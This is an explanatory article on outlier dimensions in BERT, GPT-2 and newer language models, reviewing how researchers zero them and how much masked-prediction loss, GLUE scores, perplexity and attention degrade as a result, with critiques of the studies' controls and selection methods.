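# Ablating single outlier dimensions in BERT and GPT language models

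## What is an outlier dimension, and how is one zeroed?

In a transformer language model, an outlier dimension is a coordinate of the internal vectors that has far larger values than the other coordinates for most of the text the model processes. Outlier dimensions occur in BERT, the text-encoding model Google released in 2018, in OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 (2019), and in many of their successors. A model usually has only a few among hundreds or thousands of ordinary coordinates. Researchers study them mainly by ablation, which means setting the coordinate to zero and measuring how much worse the model performs. The effect ranges from almost none to severe failure, depending on the model.

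### From tokens to predictions

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts from a stored vector for each one. In BERT-base and the smallest GPT-2, that vector has 768 numbers, and the model passes it through 12 layers. Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over other tokens and takes a weighted average of vectors derived from them. The feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. A token's hidden state is its vector after a given layer. A dimension is one fixed slot in that vector, so dimension 308 is the same slot for every token and in every layer.

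Each sublayer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. The running sum of these updates is the residual stream. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why a huge value in one slot of that stream is odd. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through full matrices, so one could rotate the stream, adjust the matrices to compensate, and get a model that computes the same function in different coordinates (LayerNorm, described below, complicates this slightly). If the slots have no special meaning, a strong signal should spread over all of them, with about 1/√d of its size in each, or roughly 1/28 for d = 768. Outlier dimensions hold values much larger than this.

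BERT is trained on masked language modelling, in which it predicts masked tokens in a passage from the words on both sides. GPT-2 predicts each token from the preceding ones only. Both models assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and they are usually scored by cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is e raised to that loss. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) measured a loss of 2.30 for the intact BERT-base on Wikipedia text. That is a perplexity of about 10, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Each extra unit of loss multiplies perplexity by about 2.7, so the same damage can look much larger in perplexity than in loss.

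### LayerNorm in BERT and in GPT-2

Both models also contain a normalisation step called LayerNorm. For a vector x with m dimensions it computes

$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} x_j, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(x_j-\mu)^2, \qquad y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta_i$$

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each dimension has its own learned scaling factor γ and bias β, which are the same for every token. The mean and standard deviation differ for each token and depend on all 768 numbers, so removing one very large value also changes the others.

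BERT applies LayerNorm after each sublayer's residual sum, an arrangement called post-LN. With x as the layer's input and y as its output, one layer is

$$a = \mathrm{LN}_1\big(x + \mathrm{Attn}(x)\big), \qquad y = \mathrm{LN}_2\big(a + \mathrm{MLP}(a)\big)$$

The attention sublayer computes an update from x, the layer adds the update to x, and LayerNorm normalises the sum. The layer then repeats these steps with the feed-forward sublayer, using the result as input. The last operation is LN₂, the output LayerNorm, so its scaling factors (γ) and biases (β) directly set the typical size of each number in the hidden state. In the first layer of the BERT-base that Kovaleva and colleagues examined, dimension 308 has a bias of −1.325, while the layer's biases average −0.037 with a standard deviation of 0.099. Its scaling factor is 0.343, less than half the layer's average, so the output at 308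 is a fairly steady negative number. In layer 9, the dimension's bias is small (0.129) and its scaling factor (1.618) is about twice the average.

GPT-2 is a pre-LN model. LayerNorm acts on the copy of the stream that each sublayer reads:

$$a = x + \mathrm{Attn}\big(\mathrm{LN}_1(x)\big), \qquad y = a + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}_2(a)\big)$$

A GPT-2 layer normalises its input x, computes the attention update from the normalised copy, and adds that update to the original x. The feed-forward step does the same with the result. Nothing normalises the residual stream itself between layers, so a large value can persist or grow. After the last layer, a final LayerNorm normalises the vector before the unembedding matrix turns it into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Setting γ₃₀₈ and β₃₀₈ to zero in BERT's output LayerNorm puts a zero in the hidden state, but doing so in a LayerNorm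 inside a GPT-2 layer zeroes the dimension only in one sublayer's input and leaves its value in the residual stream.

### Criteria for an outlier

There is no agreed threshold for calling a dimension an outlier. Kovaleva and colleagues identify outliers from the weights alone. In each layer's output LayerNorm, they look for dimensions whose scaling factor and bias both lie at least three standard deviations from the layer's mean. A dimension counts as an outlier if it meets this criterion in at least half of the layers. They loosen the rule for two models, requiring only a third of the layers for BERT-large and only two standard deviations for RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT.

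In BERT-base the rule selects dimensions 308 and 381. The paper's appendix shows that the scaling factor of 381 is below average in all twelve layers and the smallest of the 768 in several, while that of 308 is among the largest only in layers 8 to 11. "Unusual" would therefore describe these weights better than the abstract's phrase, "high-magnitude normalization parameters". The hidden-state values, however, are large. In a brief check on Wikipedia text, up to 95% of token vectors had abnormally high magnitudes at the outlier positions.

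One criterion uses activations, the values a model computes when it runs. It comes from work on quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) count a dimension as an outlier if it has values of magnitude 6 or more in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. They chose 6 because keeping all dimensions with such values in 16 bits eliminated the loss of accuracy from 8-bit storage. They set the percentages so that their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, would have exactly one outlier. These choices are sensible for compression but have no particular connection to what a dimension does. The frequency conditions also exclude many dimensions. With the magnitude threshold alone, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 outlier dimensions in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter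 model with 1,280 dimensions.

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) define outliers by rank rather than by a fixed magnitude. They rank the absolute values of all activations in a layer, over 50,000 text fragments, and call a dimension an outlier if its median activation falls in the top 1%. They find between 4 and 38 outliers, out of several thousand dimensions, in the last layers of eight newer models. Most of these are not outliers in earlier layers, so they may be a different phenomenon from BERT's dimension 308, which is an outlier through most of the network.

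Some definitions of an outlier dimension require that removing it damages the model. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) keeps the weight criterion but also requires that removing the dimension be at least five times more damaging to accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. For GPT-2, which has no output LayerNorm to inspect, Kovaleva and colleagues disabled dimensions one at a time and selected those whose removal did the most damage. Removing dimensions chosen in these ways is harmful by definition, so a link between large values and large damage is a finding only when the dimensions were selected by size alone.

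A massive activation is a single large value at one dimension and one token, whereas an outlier dimension has large values at many tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a value whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. Meta's LLaMA2-7B has at most four of them among the roughly 40,000 values in a hidden state, counted here over all the tokens of a short text. They occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. When Sun and colleagues applied the quantisation criterion to LLaMA2-7B, they found 10 outlier dimensions, which did not include 1415 or 2533.

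The distinction between outlier dimensions and massive activations is less clear in GPT-2, whose massive activations occur only at the first token. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, use the term "rogue dimensions" for dimensions whose values centre far from zero, vary a great deal, and dominate measures of similarity between vectors. In the final layer of XLNet, another transformer, dimension 667 averages 180, while the other dimensions average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. They also found that rogue dimensions in all four models they tested, including GPT-2, respond strongly to full stops, to the first position, or to both, so a dimension can look rogue on average partly because of a few extreme tokens.

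*Catch the "Tails" of BERT* (Luo, 2020) used "tails" for much the same thing in BERT and RoBERTa. An expanded version with Artur Kulmizev and Xiaoxi Mao (2021) changed the term to "outlier neurons".

### Why the index differs between studies

Luo also reports a different extreme dimension for BERT, 557, which held the smallest value in 96.3% of the sampled vectors. Neither 308 nor 381 appears in that study. The two studies used different checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights), both from the Hugging Face model library. Luo used the base-sized "cased" BERT, which distinguishes capital letters, and Kovaleva and colleagues used the "uncased" one.

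An outlier dimension's index applies only to its own checkpoint. Before training, the 768 dimensions are interchangeable, because shuffling them and rearranging the weights to match doesn't change what the network computes. Which dimensions become outliers depends on the random starting weights and the course of training. Puccetti and colleagues examined a BERT-base that Google had retrained from a new random start and found the outliers at 218 and 674 at every saved stage of that run. Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that two published copies of the same BERT-base configuration, one from Google and one from Hugging Face, have outliers in different positions and with different signs. The indices do match when two studies use the same checkpoint. For RoBERTa-base, the studies by Luo and by Puccetti and colleagues both identify 77 and 588.

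### The operations called ablation

Zero is far from an outlier dimension's usual value, so zeroing one moves the vector much more than zeroing an ordinary dimension, whose activations lie around zero. In XLNet, zeroing dimension 667 moves the vector by about 180 units, compared with less than one for a typical neighbour. Mean ablation avoids most of this shift by inserting the dimension's average value instead. Most studies used zero, however, and compared the result with a control in which they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen ordinary dimensions.

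Studies differ in what they zero. In BERT, Kovaleva and colleagues set γ and β of the chosen dimension to zero in the output LayerNorm of all twelve layers, which changes 24 of the model's 110 million parameters. Puccetti and colleagues, who used the same method, point out that this is equivalent to zeroing the dimension in the hidden state after each layer. However, the dimension does not stay at zero inside a layer. The next attention sublayer can write to it again, and LN₁ then applies its own γ and β, so the feed-forward sublayer still receives some value there before the output LayerNorm sets it back to zero.

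That method does not work for GPT-2, for the reason given above. Kovaleva and colleagues instead zeroed the weights and biases through which the feed-forward sublayers write to the dimension. In GPT-2 large, this changes roughly 180,000 parameters, or 0.024% of the model. This is far more than the BERT method changes, but it may leave part of the large value in place because the attention sublayers and initial token vectors can still write to the dimension.

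Other experiments intervene at a single layer. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one dimension in one of the last four layers, again through the LayerNorm parameters, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed, whether or not the predictions got worse. Sun and colleagues zeroed only the few massive activations, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run on the altered hidden state. To measure the effect on attention, Dettmers and colleagues zeroed the outlier dimensions before each layer's attention step but passed the original values on, so that errors could not accumulate. They let the altered hidden states continue through the model when measuring perplexity.

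The mildest method is to zero the outlier dimensions after the model has finished running. Luo did this to vectors taken from BERT and RoBERTa before comparing the vectors. No layer received the altered vectors, so this test can show what information the remaining 767 or 766 numbers hold but cannot disrupt the model's computation. Macocco and colleagues zero dimensions almost as late, in the last layer's output, but still test prediction. Only the multiplication by the unembedding matrix remains at that point, so any change in the token scores is the dimension's direct contribution.

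## What happens to BERT when one outlier dimension is zeroed?

Zeroing dimension 308 in BERT-base raises the model's loss on masked words from 2.30 to 3.33. Zeroing an ordinary dimension raises it to 2.31 on average. Kovaleva and colleagues reported these numbers and similar ones for five related models, and a follow-up study reproduced the effect in fine-tuned models. The damage is almost certainly real, but it is harder to say whether the size of the dimension's values causes it, partly because of how the researchers chose the dimensions they zeroed and the ones they compared them with.

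### Masked prediction in six models

Kovaleva and colleagues tested the small, medium, base and large versions of BERT (4, 8, 12 and 24 layers), a multilingual BERT, and RoBERTa. They masked 15% of the tokens in sequences of up to 256 tokens from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured each model's loss in predicting them. They then zeroed one dimension in every layer's output LayerNorm and measured the loss again, repeating this for every dimension. They also zeroed all of a model's outliers at once and compared the result with the average result of zeroing the same number of ordinary dimensions, drawn at random 1,000 times.

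Each cell below gives the loss, with the perplexity in brackets. The models have different vocabularies, so the perplexities are best compared within a row.

| Model | Intact | One random dimension | Most damaging outlier | All outliers | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2.26 (9.6) | 2.26 (9.6) | 2.44 (11.5) | 2.93 (18.7) | 2 |
| BERT-medium | 2.00 (7.4) | 2.01 (7.5) | 2.87 (17.6) | 3.21 (24.8) | 2 |
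| BERT-base | 2.30 (10.0) | 2.31 (10.1) | 3.33 (27.9) | 4.53 (93) | 2 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 (9.8) | 2.29 (9.9) | 3.22 (25.0) | 5.49 (242) | 3 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 (6.9) | 1.95 (7.0) | 3.21 (24.8) | 6.92 (1,012) | 3 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 (7.3) | 2.03 (7.6) | 5.23 (187) | 7.85 (2,566) | 2 |

In some models, zeroing two or three random dimensions did slightly more harm than zeroing one, but it never raised the loss by more than 0.04.

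RoBERTa degrades most. Its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a model that gave each one equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8. RoBERTa's loss is still lower than that with the dimension zeroed, though favouring common words might be enough to achieve this.

Zeroing one outlier dimension's scaling factors and biases across RoBERTa's twelve layers, 24 parameters in all, raises the loss from 1.99 to 5.23, which is 2.6 times as large. Kovaleva and colleagues write that removing only 24 parameters makes the loss almost four times as large, but in their table that figure fits the removal of both outliers, or 48 parameters (7.85, or 3.9 times). The ratio of two losses is an awkward measure in any case. Removing one dimension multiplies RoBERTa's perplexity by about 26, and removing both multiplies it by about 350.

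The paper also stresses that the ablation changes less than 0.0001% of the model's weights. This is correct but makes the intervention look smaller than it is, because zeroing those 24 weights removes one of the 768 numbers in every token's hidden state after every layer. That is 0.13% of hidden-state values, roughly 6,000 times the share of weights. The random control removes the same number of values, so the comparison between outliers and ordinary dimensions is still valid.

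Among the four English BERT models, removing all outliers raises the loss more in larger models, with increases ranging from 0.67 in BERT-small to 3.21 in BERT-large. But the procedure zeroes each dimension more often in larger models because they have more layers, and it removes three dimensions from BERT-large but only two from each of the others. The trend may therefore not mean that larger models depend more on their outliers.

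In BERT-base, zeroing both outliers does much more harm than zeroing each one separately. The loss rises by 1.02 without 308 and by only 0.14 without 381, but by 2.23 without both. Removing 381 therefore adds about 1.2 to the loss when 308 is already gone. Two explanations fit these numbers. The dimensions may do overlapping work, so that either can partly compensate for the other, or a network that is already disrupted may handle a further disturbance badly, whatever the dimensions do. The same thing happens in the Vision Transformer, an image classifier built on the same architecture, which Puccetti and colleagues tested on pictures from 100 categories. Its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 92.3% without dimension 759, to 90.5% without 187, and to 84.9% without both.

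In preliminary tests, Kovaleva and colleagues also zeroed the outlier positions in BERT's input embeddings (the stored token vectors and what the model adds to them) and in the weight matrices of its linear layers, and found no significant change. A likely reason is that the output LayerNorm still adds its bias at dimension 308, so the hidden state gets a value there regardless of the earlier weights.

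### What the damaged models write

Kovaleva and colleagues illustrated these losses by masking six words in a passage about the film *Ghostbusters*: "released", "1984", "acclaim", "received", "action" and "repeatedly". The intact RoBERTa recovered four and gave plausible answers for the other two, "1986" and "often". With two random dimensions zeroed, its answers were the same except that "particularly" replaced "often".

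Without its two outlier dimensions, RoBERTa predicted none of the six masked tokens correctly. It put "never" for "released", a comma for "acclaim", "dinner" for "action" and an end-of-sequence marker for the year. It also garbled unmasked words, turning the film's title into a curly bracket followed by "lock" and dropping the word "performance". The loss covers only the tokens selected for prediction, so it doesn't measure most of the damage to unmasked words.

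BERT-base's output remains more readable after the same ablation, as its perplexity of 93 would suggest. In a sentence about something "lifting his spirits", the intact model recovered "spirits", while the damaged one wrote "shoulders", which fits the grammar. The damaged model did worse on other gaps, and in one example described ice as water in a "yu" state.

### Scores on GLUE after fine-tuning

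Researchers usually fine-tune BERT, training it further on labelled examples of one task, rather than use it to fill in blanks. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks. They then zeroed the outlier dimensions and tested the models on held-out examples. A model that loses these dimensions before fine-tuning recovers most of its performance, so the order of the steps matters.

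The original study used a single starting point for fine-tuning throughout. Puccetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with five fine-tuning runs per task and a lower learning rate. Their replication is not entirely independent, since Anna Rogers co-wrote both papers, but it reports the spread between runs, which the original does not. In the table, the first number in each pair comes from the original study and the second from the replication. The last three columns show the change in points.

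| Task | Intact score | Without 308 | Without 381 | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is a sentence acceptable English?) | 56.8 / 56.9 | −2.2 / −9.6 | −22.2 / −23.1 | −32.3 / −41.0 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 84.1 / 84.5 | −2.2 / −3.1 | −13.7 / −11.3 | −27.9 / −26.1 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 90.6 / 91.4 | −1.9 / −2.5 | −7.3 / −11.1 | −12.2 / −16.9 |
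| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 89.8 / 91.1 | −1.0 / −2.0 | −10.8 / −11.3 | −13.0 / −16.5 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 92.5 / 92.8 | −0.6 / −2.0 | −3.4 / −4.9 | −20.8 / −16.8 |
| RTE (a small test like MNLI) | 61.7 / 66.3 | −7.2 / −4.2 | −5.0 / −10.5 | −10.0 / −11.0 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 87.2 / 84.3 | −10.5 / −30.3 | −4.6 / −19.7 | −8.6 / −29.2 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 88.8 / 89.0 | −23.4 / −32.1 | −4.4 / −10.9 | −44.1 / −53.3 |

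When both outliers are removed, the replication's average MNLI score falls from 84.5 to 58.4, with a standard deviation of 3.3 between runs. Removing two random dimensions leaves it at 84.5. Across all tasks, removing a random pair lowers scores by at most about one point in either study. Kovaleva and colleagues also removed one outlier together with one ordinary dimension, which did the same damage as removing the outlier alone. On SST-2, removing the outliers separately lowers the score by 0.6 and 3.4 points, while removing both lowers it by 20.8. The steep extra loss therefore occurs only when the second dimension removed is also an outlier.

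Some of the scores vary widely between runs. In the replication, STS-B without dimension 308 averages 56.9 with a standard deviation of 17.4, and the standard deviation for MRPC is 12.3. The largest drop that Kovaleva and colleagues report, 44 points, comes from a single run on one of these tasks, and a different run could easily have given a drop of 30 or 60 points.

Points on different tasks are also not equivalent. CoLA and STS-B use correlation scores, on which guessing scores about zero, whereas guessing among MNLI's three answers scores about 33. This difference in scales explains much of Kovaleva and colleagues' observation that CoLA and STS-B are the worst affected. Removing both outliers eliminates about 57% of the original run's margin over guessing on CoLA, 55% on MNLI and 50% on STS-B.

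So the fine-tuned BERT keeps nearly half of its ability on these three tasks, while RoBERTa keeps much less. Without dimensions 77 and 588, RoBERTa's score falls from 87.6 to 44.9 on MNLI and from 89.1 to 5.4 on STS-B. On QNLI, a yes-or-no task, it falls from 92.7 to 50.6, which is about chance level. Most of the loss comes from dimension 588. Removing it alone lowers the MNLI score to 59.4, while removing 77 alone lowers it only to 85.5. Puccetti and colleagues don't report how much these RoBERTa scores vary between runs, so small differences among them mean little.

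### Why 308 and 381 damage different tasks

Whether outlier dimension 308 or 381 matters more in BERT-base depends on the test. Removing 308 does far more harm to masked prediction, but removing 381 does more harm on MNLI and CoLA. In the original study, removing 381 lowers the score by 13.7 points on MNLI and 22.2 on CoLA, while removing 308 lowers each by about 2. Removing 381 is also more harmful on QNLI, QQP and SST-2, while removing 308 is more harmful on STS-B and MRPC. The two studies agree on which removal does more harm in every task except RTE, one of the eight, which has only 277 validation examples.

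This makes it hard to argue that one dimension is simply more important than the other, or that zeroing it simply disturbs the network more, because a larger disturbance should do more harm on every task. However, each task has its own fine-tuned copy of BERT, and fine-tuning may have changed how strongly each copy reacts to losing dimension 308 or 381.

When Puccetti and colleagues zeroed each outlier in one layer at a time, zeroing dimension 381 did the most damage in layers 4 to 6, on both MNLI and masked prediction. Zeroing dimension 308 damaged masked prediction most in layers 10 and 11, near the output. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning mostly changes the layers near the output. Puccetti and colleagues therefore suggest that fine-tuning reduces the model's dependence on 308 but not on 381.

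On this account, 308 should matter less after fine-tuning on any task, but STS-B and MRPC seem to contradict it. The amount of training might explain the exceptions. Kovaleva and colleagues found that zeroing 308 did more harm than zeroing 381 on STS-B, MRPC and RTE, which have the fewest training examples of the eight tasks. Each has between about 2,500 and 5,700, compared with 8,500 for CoLA and 393,000 for MNLI. Less fine-tuning would leave the late layers closer to their pre-trained state, in which 308 matters a great deal. But the replication found the opposite on RTE, and with so few tasks the match could easily be chance. Fine-tuning BERT on a few thousand MNLI examples and then zeroing 308 would test this explanation and take little compute.

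Removing dimension 381 barely raises BERT's masked-prediction loss, but Puccetti and colleagues found that it shifted the word classes of BERT's guesses much more than removing 308 did. A dimension can apparently change what kind of word the model guesses without adding much to its average loss.

### Does the size of the weights explain the damage?

Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that size alone does not explain it. In their view, what matters is that large scaling factors and biases occur at the same position throughout the model. They tested this by zeroing pairs (a scaling factor and the bias that goes with it) wherever in the network the largest ones happened to be. One version ranked the pairs by scaling factor and another by bias. These are the losses for BERT-base, which starts from 2.30:

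| What they zeroed | 12 pairs | 24 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 2.31 | 2.32 |
| Pairs with the largest scaling factors | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| Pairs with the largest biases | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Outlier dimensions | 3.32 (308) or 2.44 (381) | 4.53 (both) |

With 24 pairs, removing the outlier dimensions is clearly more damaging than removing the largest biases, with a perplexity of 93 against 31. With 12 pairs, there is hardly a difference. Removing the twelve largest biases gives a loss of 3.21, close to the 3.32 for dimension 308 and far above the 2.44 for dimension 381. Taken at face value, the left-hand column suggests that removing large biases is damaging whichever dimensions they are in, which is nearly the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

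Both readings of this comparison are doubtful because many of the largest biases are probably at 308 and 381 themselves. According to the appendix of Kovaleva and colleagues' paper, the largest bias is at 308 in six of the twelve layers and at 381 in two more. Seven of the biases at these two positions exceed 0.66 in magnitude, while the standard deviation within a layer is between 0.05 and 0.10. A ranking over the whole model is therefore likely to include several of them, and the control would then partly repeat the experiment it was meant to check.

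The ranking by scaling factor has the same problem. Dimension 308 has the largest scaling factor in layers 8 to 11, at 1.16 to 1.67 compared with layer averages of about 0.8. Those four pairs are very likely among the top twelve, and they may be responsible for most of the damage. Zeroing twelve more pairs adds only 0.02 to the loss, about what one would expect if those pairs were ordinary. The total is also not far from the 2.81 that Kovaleva and colleagues report for zeroing both outlier dimensions in only the last four layers. A clean control would have zeroed the largest weights outside dimensions 308 and 381, but they do not report one.

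These tests also use the wrong ranking if the question is about large hidden-state values. A LayerNorm output depends on the normalised input as well as the scaling factor and bias, so it can be huge even when the bias is modest. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported in *Outlier Suppression* that some LayerNorm outputs in a BERT fine-tuned on SST-2 went down to about −60, while the biases lay roughly between 0 and 3. Their example of a dimension with both an extreme scaling factor and an extreme output was 308. Kovaleva and colleagues never compared 308 with other dimensions that reach similar hidden-state values, and BERT-base may not have any.

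Very large values elsewhere in these networks can be unimportant to the model's predictions. Wei and colleagues capped the largest activations in a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on QNLI, reducing everything between 10 and 100 to 10. Accuracy stayed at 91.02%, but it dropped to 85.93% when they lowered the cap further. Only about 3% of the tokens had values above 10. This is only indirect evidence about BERT's outlier dimensions, because these activations lie inside the feed-forward sublayer and a value capped at 10 is still large.

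### When the definition includes the damage

Puccetti and colleagues explain in an appendix how they applied their requirement that removing an outlier do five times as much damage on MNLI as removing a random dimension. They shortlist dimensions by weight size, fine-tune the model, see which removals do the most harm, and list the two worst. Citing those two as evidence that removing outliers is damaging would be circular, because they were selected for that damage. The threshold is also odd, since removing a random dimension from BERT-base leaves the average MNLI score unchanged at 84.5, which makes five times the average damage zero.

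For BERT-base, the original study avoids circular reasoning because it selects dimensions by their weights alone. The candidate lists in its appendix make it possible to check the other models. The dimensions that stand out for both their scaling factors and their biases are 276 and 444 in BERT-small, 400 and 427 in BERT-medium, and 159, 327 and 757 in multilingual BERT. These counts match how many dimensions Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed in each model. In all four models, then, they could have picked the dimensions without knowing what removal would do, so the damage is a genuine finding.

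The choice of outliers is less clear-cut for RoBERTa. Its list has nine dimensions with unusual biases and none with unusual scaling factors, and the researchers loosened their threshold to arrive at two outliers, 77 and 588. Other research supports this choice. In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, the expanded version of Luo's study, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2021) identified the same two dimensions by the size of the values in RoBERTa's vectors. They also found both among four extreme dimensions in one of its positional embeddings, the learned vectors that mark a token's place in the sequence.

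For three other models, Kovaleva and colleagues did choose which dimensions to remove by how much damage the removal caused. They zeroed each dimension of ELECTRA, XLNet and BART (tested as a text summariser) separately, then zeroed the two whose removal had done the most damage together. The loss rose from 4.8 to 8.1 in ELECTRA, from 5.2 to 8.4 in XLNet and from 3.1 to 4.4 in BART. Each model evidently depends heavily on a few dimensions, but the experiment doesn't show whether those dimensions are large.

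Training checkpoints can show when a dimension becomes large and when removing it starts to hurt the model. Kovaleva and colleagues trained a BERT-medium from scratch and found that the weights of dimension 417 diverged from the rest after about 50,000 steps, around the time the model's predictions began to improve. Puccetti and colleagues point out that the warm-up phase, in which the learning rate gradually rises, ended at about the same time, so the timing may be only weak evidence of a link between the diverging weights and the improvement.

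They therefore used checkpoints from Google's retraining of BERT-base, saved over two million steps. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on MNLI and removed candidate outlier dimensions 218 and 674, separately and together. From about step 80,000, removing 218 clearly lowered accuracy. The damage grew until roughly the millionth step, when the intact model scored 83.5%. After that, the damage fluctuated between checkpoints, and the damaged model's accuracy slowly recovered. Fine-tuning from the same initial classifier each time did not remove the fluctuations.

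Removing dimension 674 alone did not produce the expected drop in accuracy. Puccetti and colleagues saw something similar in their own BERT-medium, where removing dimension 378 lowered MNLI accuracy from 79.6 to 66.9, but removing 281 lowered it only to 78.8. Their definition, strictly applied, seems to exclude 674, but they keep it in their list of outliers. Keeping it adds a counterexample to the idea that a model always needs its dimensions with unusually large weights.

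## Do GPT-2 and later autoregressive models collapse in the same way?

Autoregressive models, which predict each token from the preceding ones, do not all react like BERT. In GPT-2 large, removing the most harmful single dimension barely raises the loss. In Qwen-3-8B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, removing one dimension can reduce exam scores to chance. Experiments with results between these extremes zeroed several dimensions together, so they cannot show what any one of them contributes. The results are also harder to compare than those for BERT because researchers used different operations and measures of damage.

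### One dimension or six in GPT-2 large

Kovaleva and colleagues ablated the dimensions of GPT-2 large (770 million parameters) one at a time. Ablating the most damaging one raised the loss on Wikipedia text from 3.0 to 3.2, or perplexity from about 20 to about 25. In RoBERTa, ablating the worst single dimension multiplied perplexity by 26.

Disabling six dimensions of GPT-2 large together raised perplexity more than 300-fold. This corresponds to a loss increase of at least 5.7, similar to the increase in RoBERTa without its two outliers. The paper reports this result in one sentence, with no random control, but the increase is far too large to be the sum of six small effects. If disabling the worst dimension raises the loss by 0.2 and the effects simply add up, disabling all six should raise it by at most 1.2, which would roughly triple perplexity.

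Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found a more extreme version of this pattern in newer models. They looked for small sets of units whose joint removal destroys a model, where a unit is a single output of one component in one layer. Most of the units they found belong to the matrix through which a feed-forward sublayer writes to the residual stream. In Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct they found four, and then masked every combination of them:

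| Units masked | Perplexity (intact: 17.9) |
|---|---|
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | about 1,600,000 |

The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a perplexity of about 128,000. The damaged model's perplexity is even higher, which means it puts high probability on wrong tokens. The search method stops at the unit that pushes perplexity past ten times its original value, so it guarantees some increase between three units and four, but not one as large as the jump from 25 to 1.6 million.

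If a model still works with any three units removed but fails when the fourth is removed too, several units seem to perform the same function. The six dimensions in GPT-2 large may be redundant in the same way, but the ablation methods differ. Qin and colleagues masked single units in particular layers, while Kovaleva and colleagues blocked the feed-forward writes to a dimension throughout the model.

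### What the GPT-2 test leaves in place

The small effect of removing one dimension from GPT-2 large may be partly due to the method. In a pre-LN model, the value at dimension j after the last of L layers is a sum:

$$h_j = e_j + \sum_{l=1}^{L} a_j^{(l)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m_j^{(l)}$$

Here e is the token's initial vector (including its position), a⁽ˡ⁾ is the update from the attention sublayer in layer l, and m⁽ˡ⁾ is the update from the feed-forward sublayer. The GPT-2 test removes only the m terms, while the BERT test sets the whole value at j to zero after every layer.

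A rise of only 0.2 could mean that GPT-2 large hardly uses the dimension, or that much of the dimension's value survived the ablation. Recording the value at j before and after the ablation would distinguish the two. Setting the hidden state itself to zero at j after every layer would also help, since that is the direct counterpart of the BERT test.

The comparison with other models in the same experiment is inconclusive. Kovaleva and colleagues used the LayerNorm method to disable two dimensions in each of these models, compared with one in GPT-2 large. Perplexity rose about 27-fold in ELECTRA's generator (a small masked language model), about 25-fold in XLNet and 3.7-fold in BART. In BART, they disabled dimensions only in the encoder, which reads the article, and left the decoder, which writes the summary, intact.

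XLNet is the most useful comparison because it is autoregressive (it predicts tokens one after another, in shuffled order) but uses BERT's post-LN arrangement. It breaks down much as BERT does. Autoregressive prediction alone therefore doesn't seem to protect a model from collapse, and the arrangement of LayerNorm, or the different ablation operation it required, is a better candidate explanation. However, XLNet was already predicting poorly before ablation, with a loss of 5.2, or a perplexity of about 180.

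### Up to seven dimensions at once

The best-known evidence on GPT-type models comes from the quantisation study by Dettmers and colleagues, who examined ten models with 117 million to 13 billion parameters: four sizes of GPT-2, five models from Meta, and GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI. In each, they zeroed all the dimensions that met their outlier criterion, at most seven per model.

They measured two effects, one of them on attention. For each token, they recorded the largest attention weight (a token's weights sum to 100%), which they call the "top-1 softmax probability". This is not the probability of the predicted next token. When they zeroed the outlier dimensions in one layer's attention input at a time, the average largest weight fell from about 40% to about 20%, so attention became much more spread out. Zeroing seven random dimensions lowered the average by at most 0.3%.

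They also measured the effect on prediction by letting the altered hidden states continue through the model. Perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000%, compared with 0.1% when they altered seven random dimensions. The rise is equivalent to 7 to 11 times the original perplexity, or an extra loss of 1.9 to 2.4. BERT-base's loss rises by about as much (2.23) without its two outliers.

This is a group ablation, and it says little about any single dimension. The damage might come mostly from one of the seven, or it might appear only when several are missing, as in Llama. Dettmers and colleagues don't break the perplexity figures down by model either. They do so only for attention:

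| Model | Outlier dimensions zeroed | Largest attention weight, intact | After zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117M | 1 | 45% | 19% |
| GPT-2, 345M | 2 | 45% | 19% |
| GPT-2, 762M (large) | 2 | 41% | 18% |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 2 | 41% | 25% |
| Meta, 125M | 2 | 32% | 24% |
| Meta, 1.3B | 4 | 39% | 15% |
| Meta, 2.7B | 5 | 45% | 13% |
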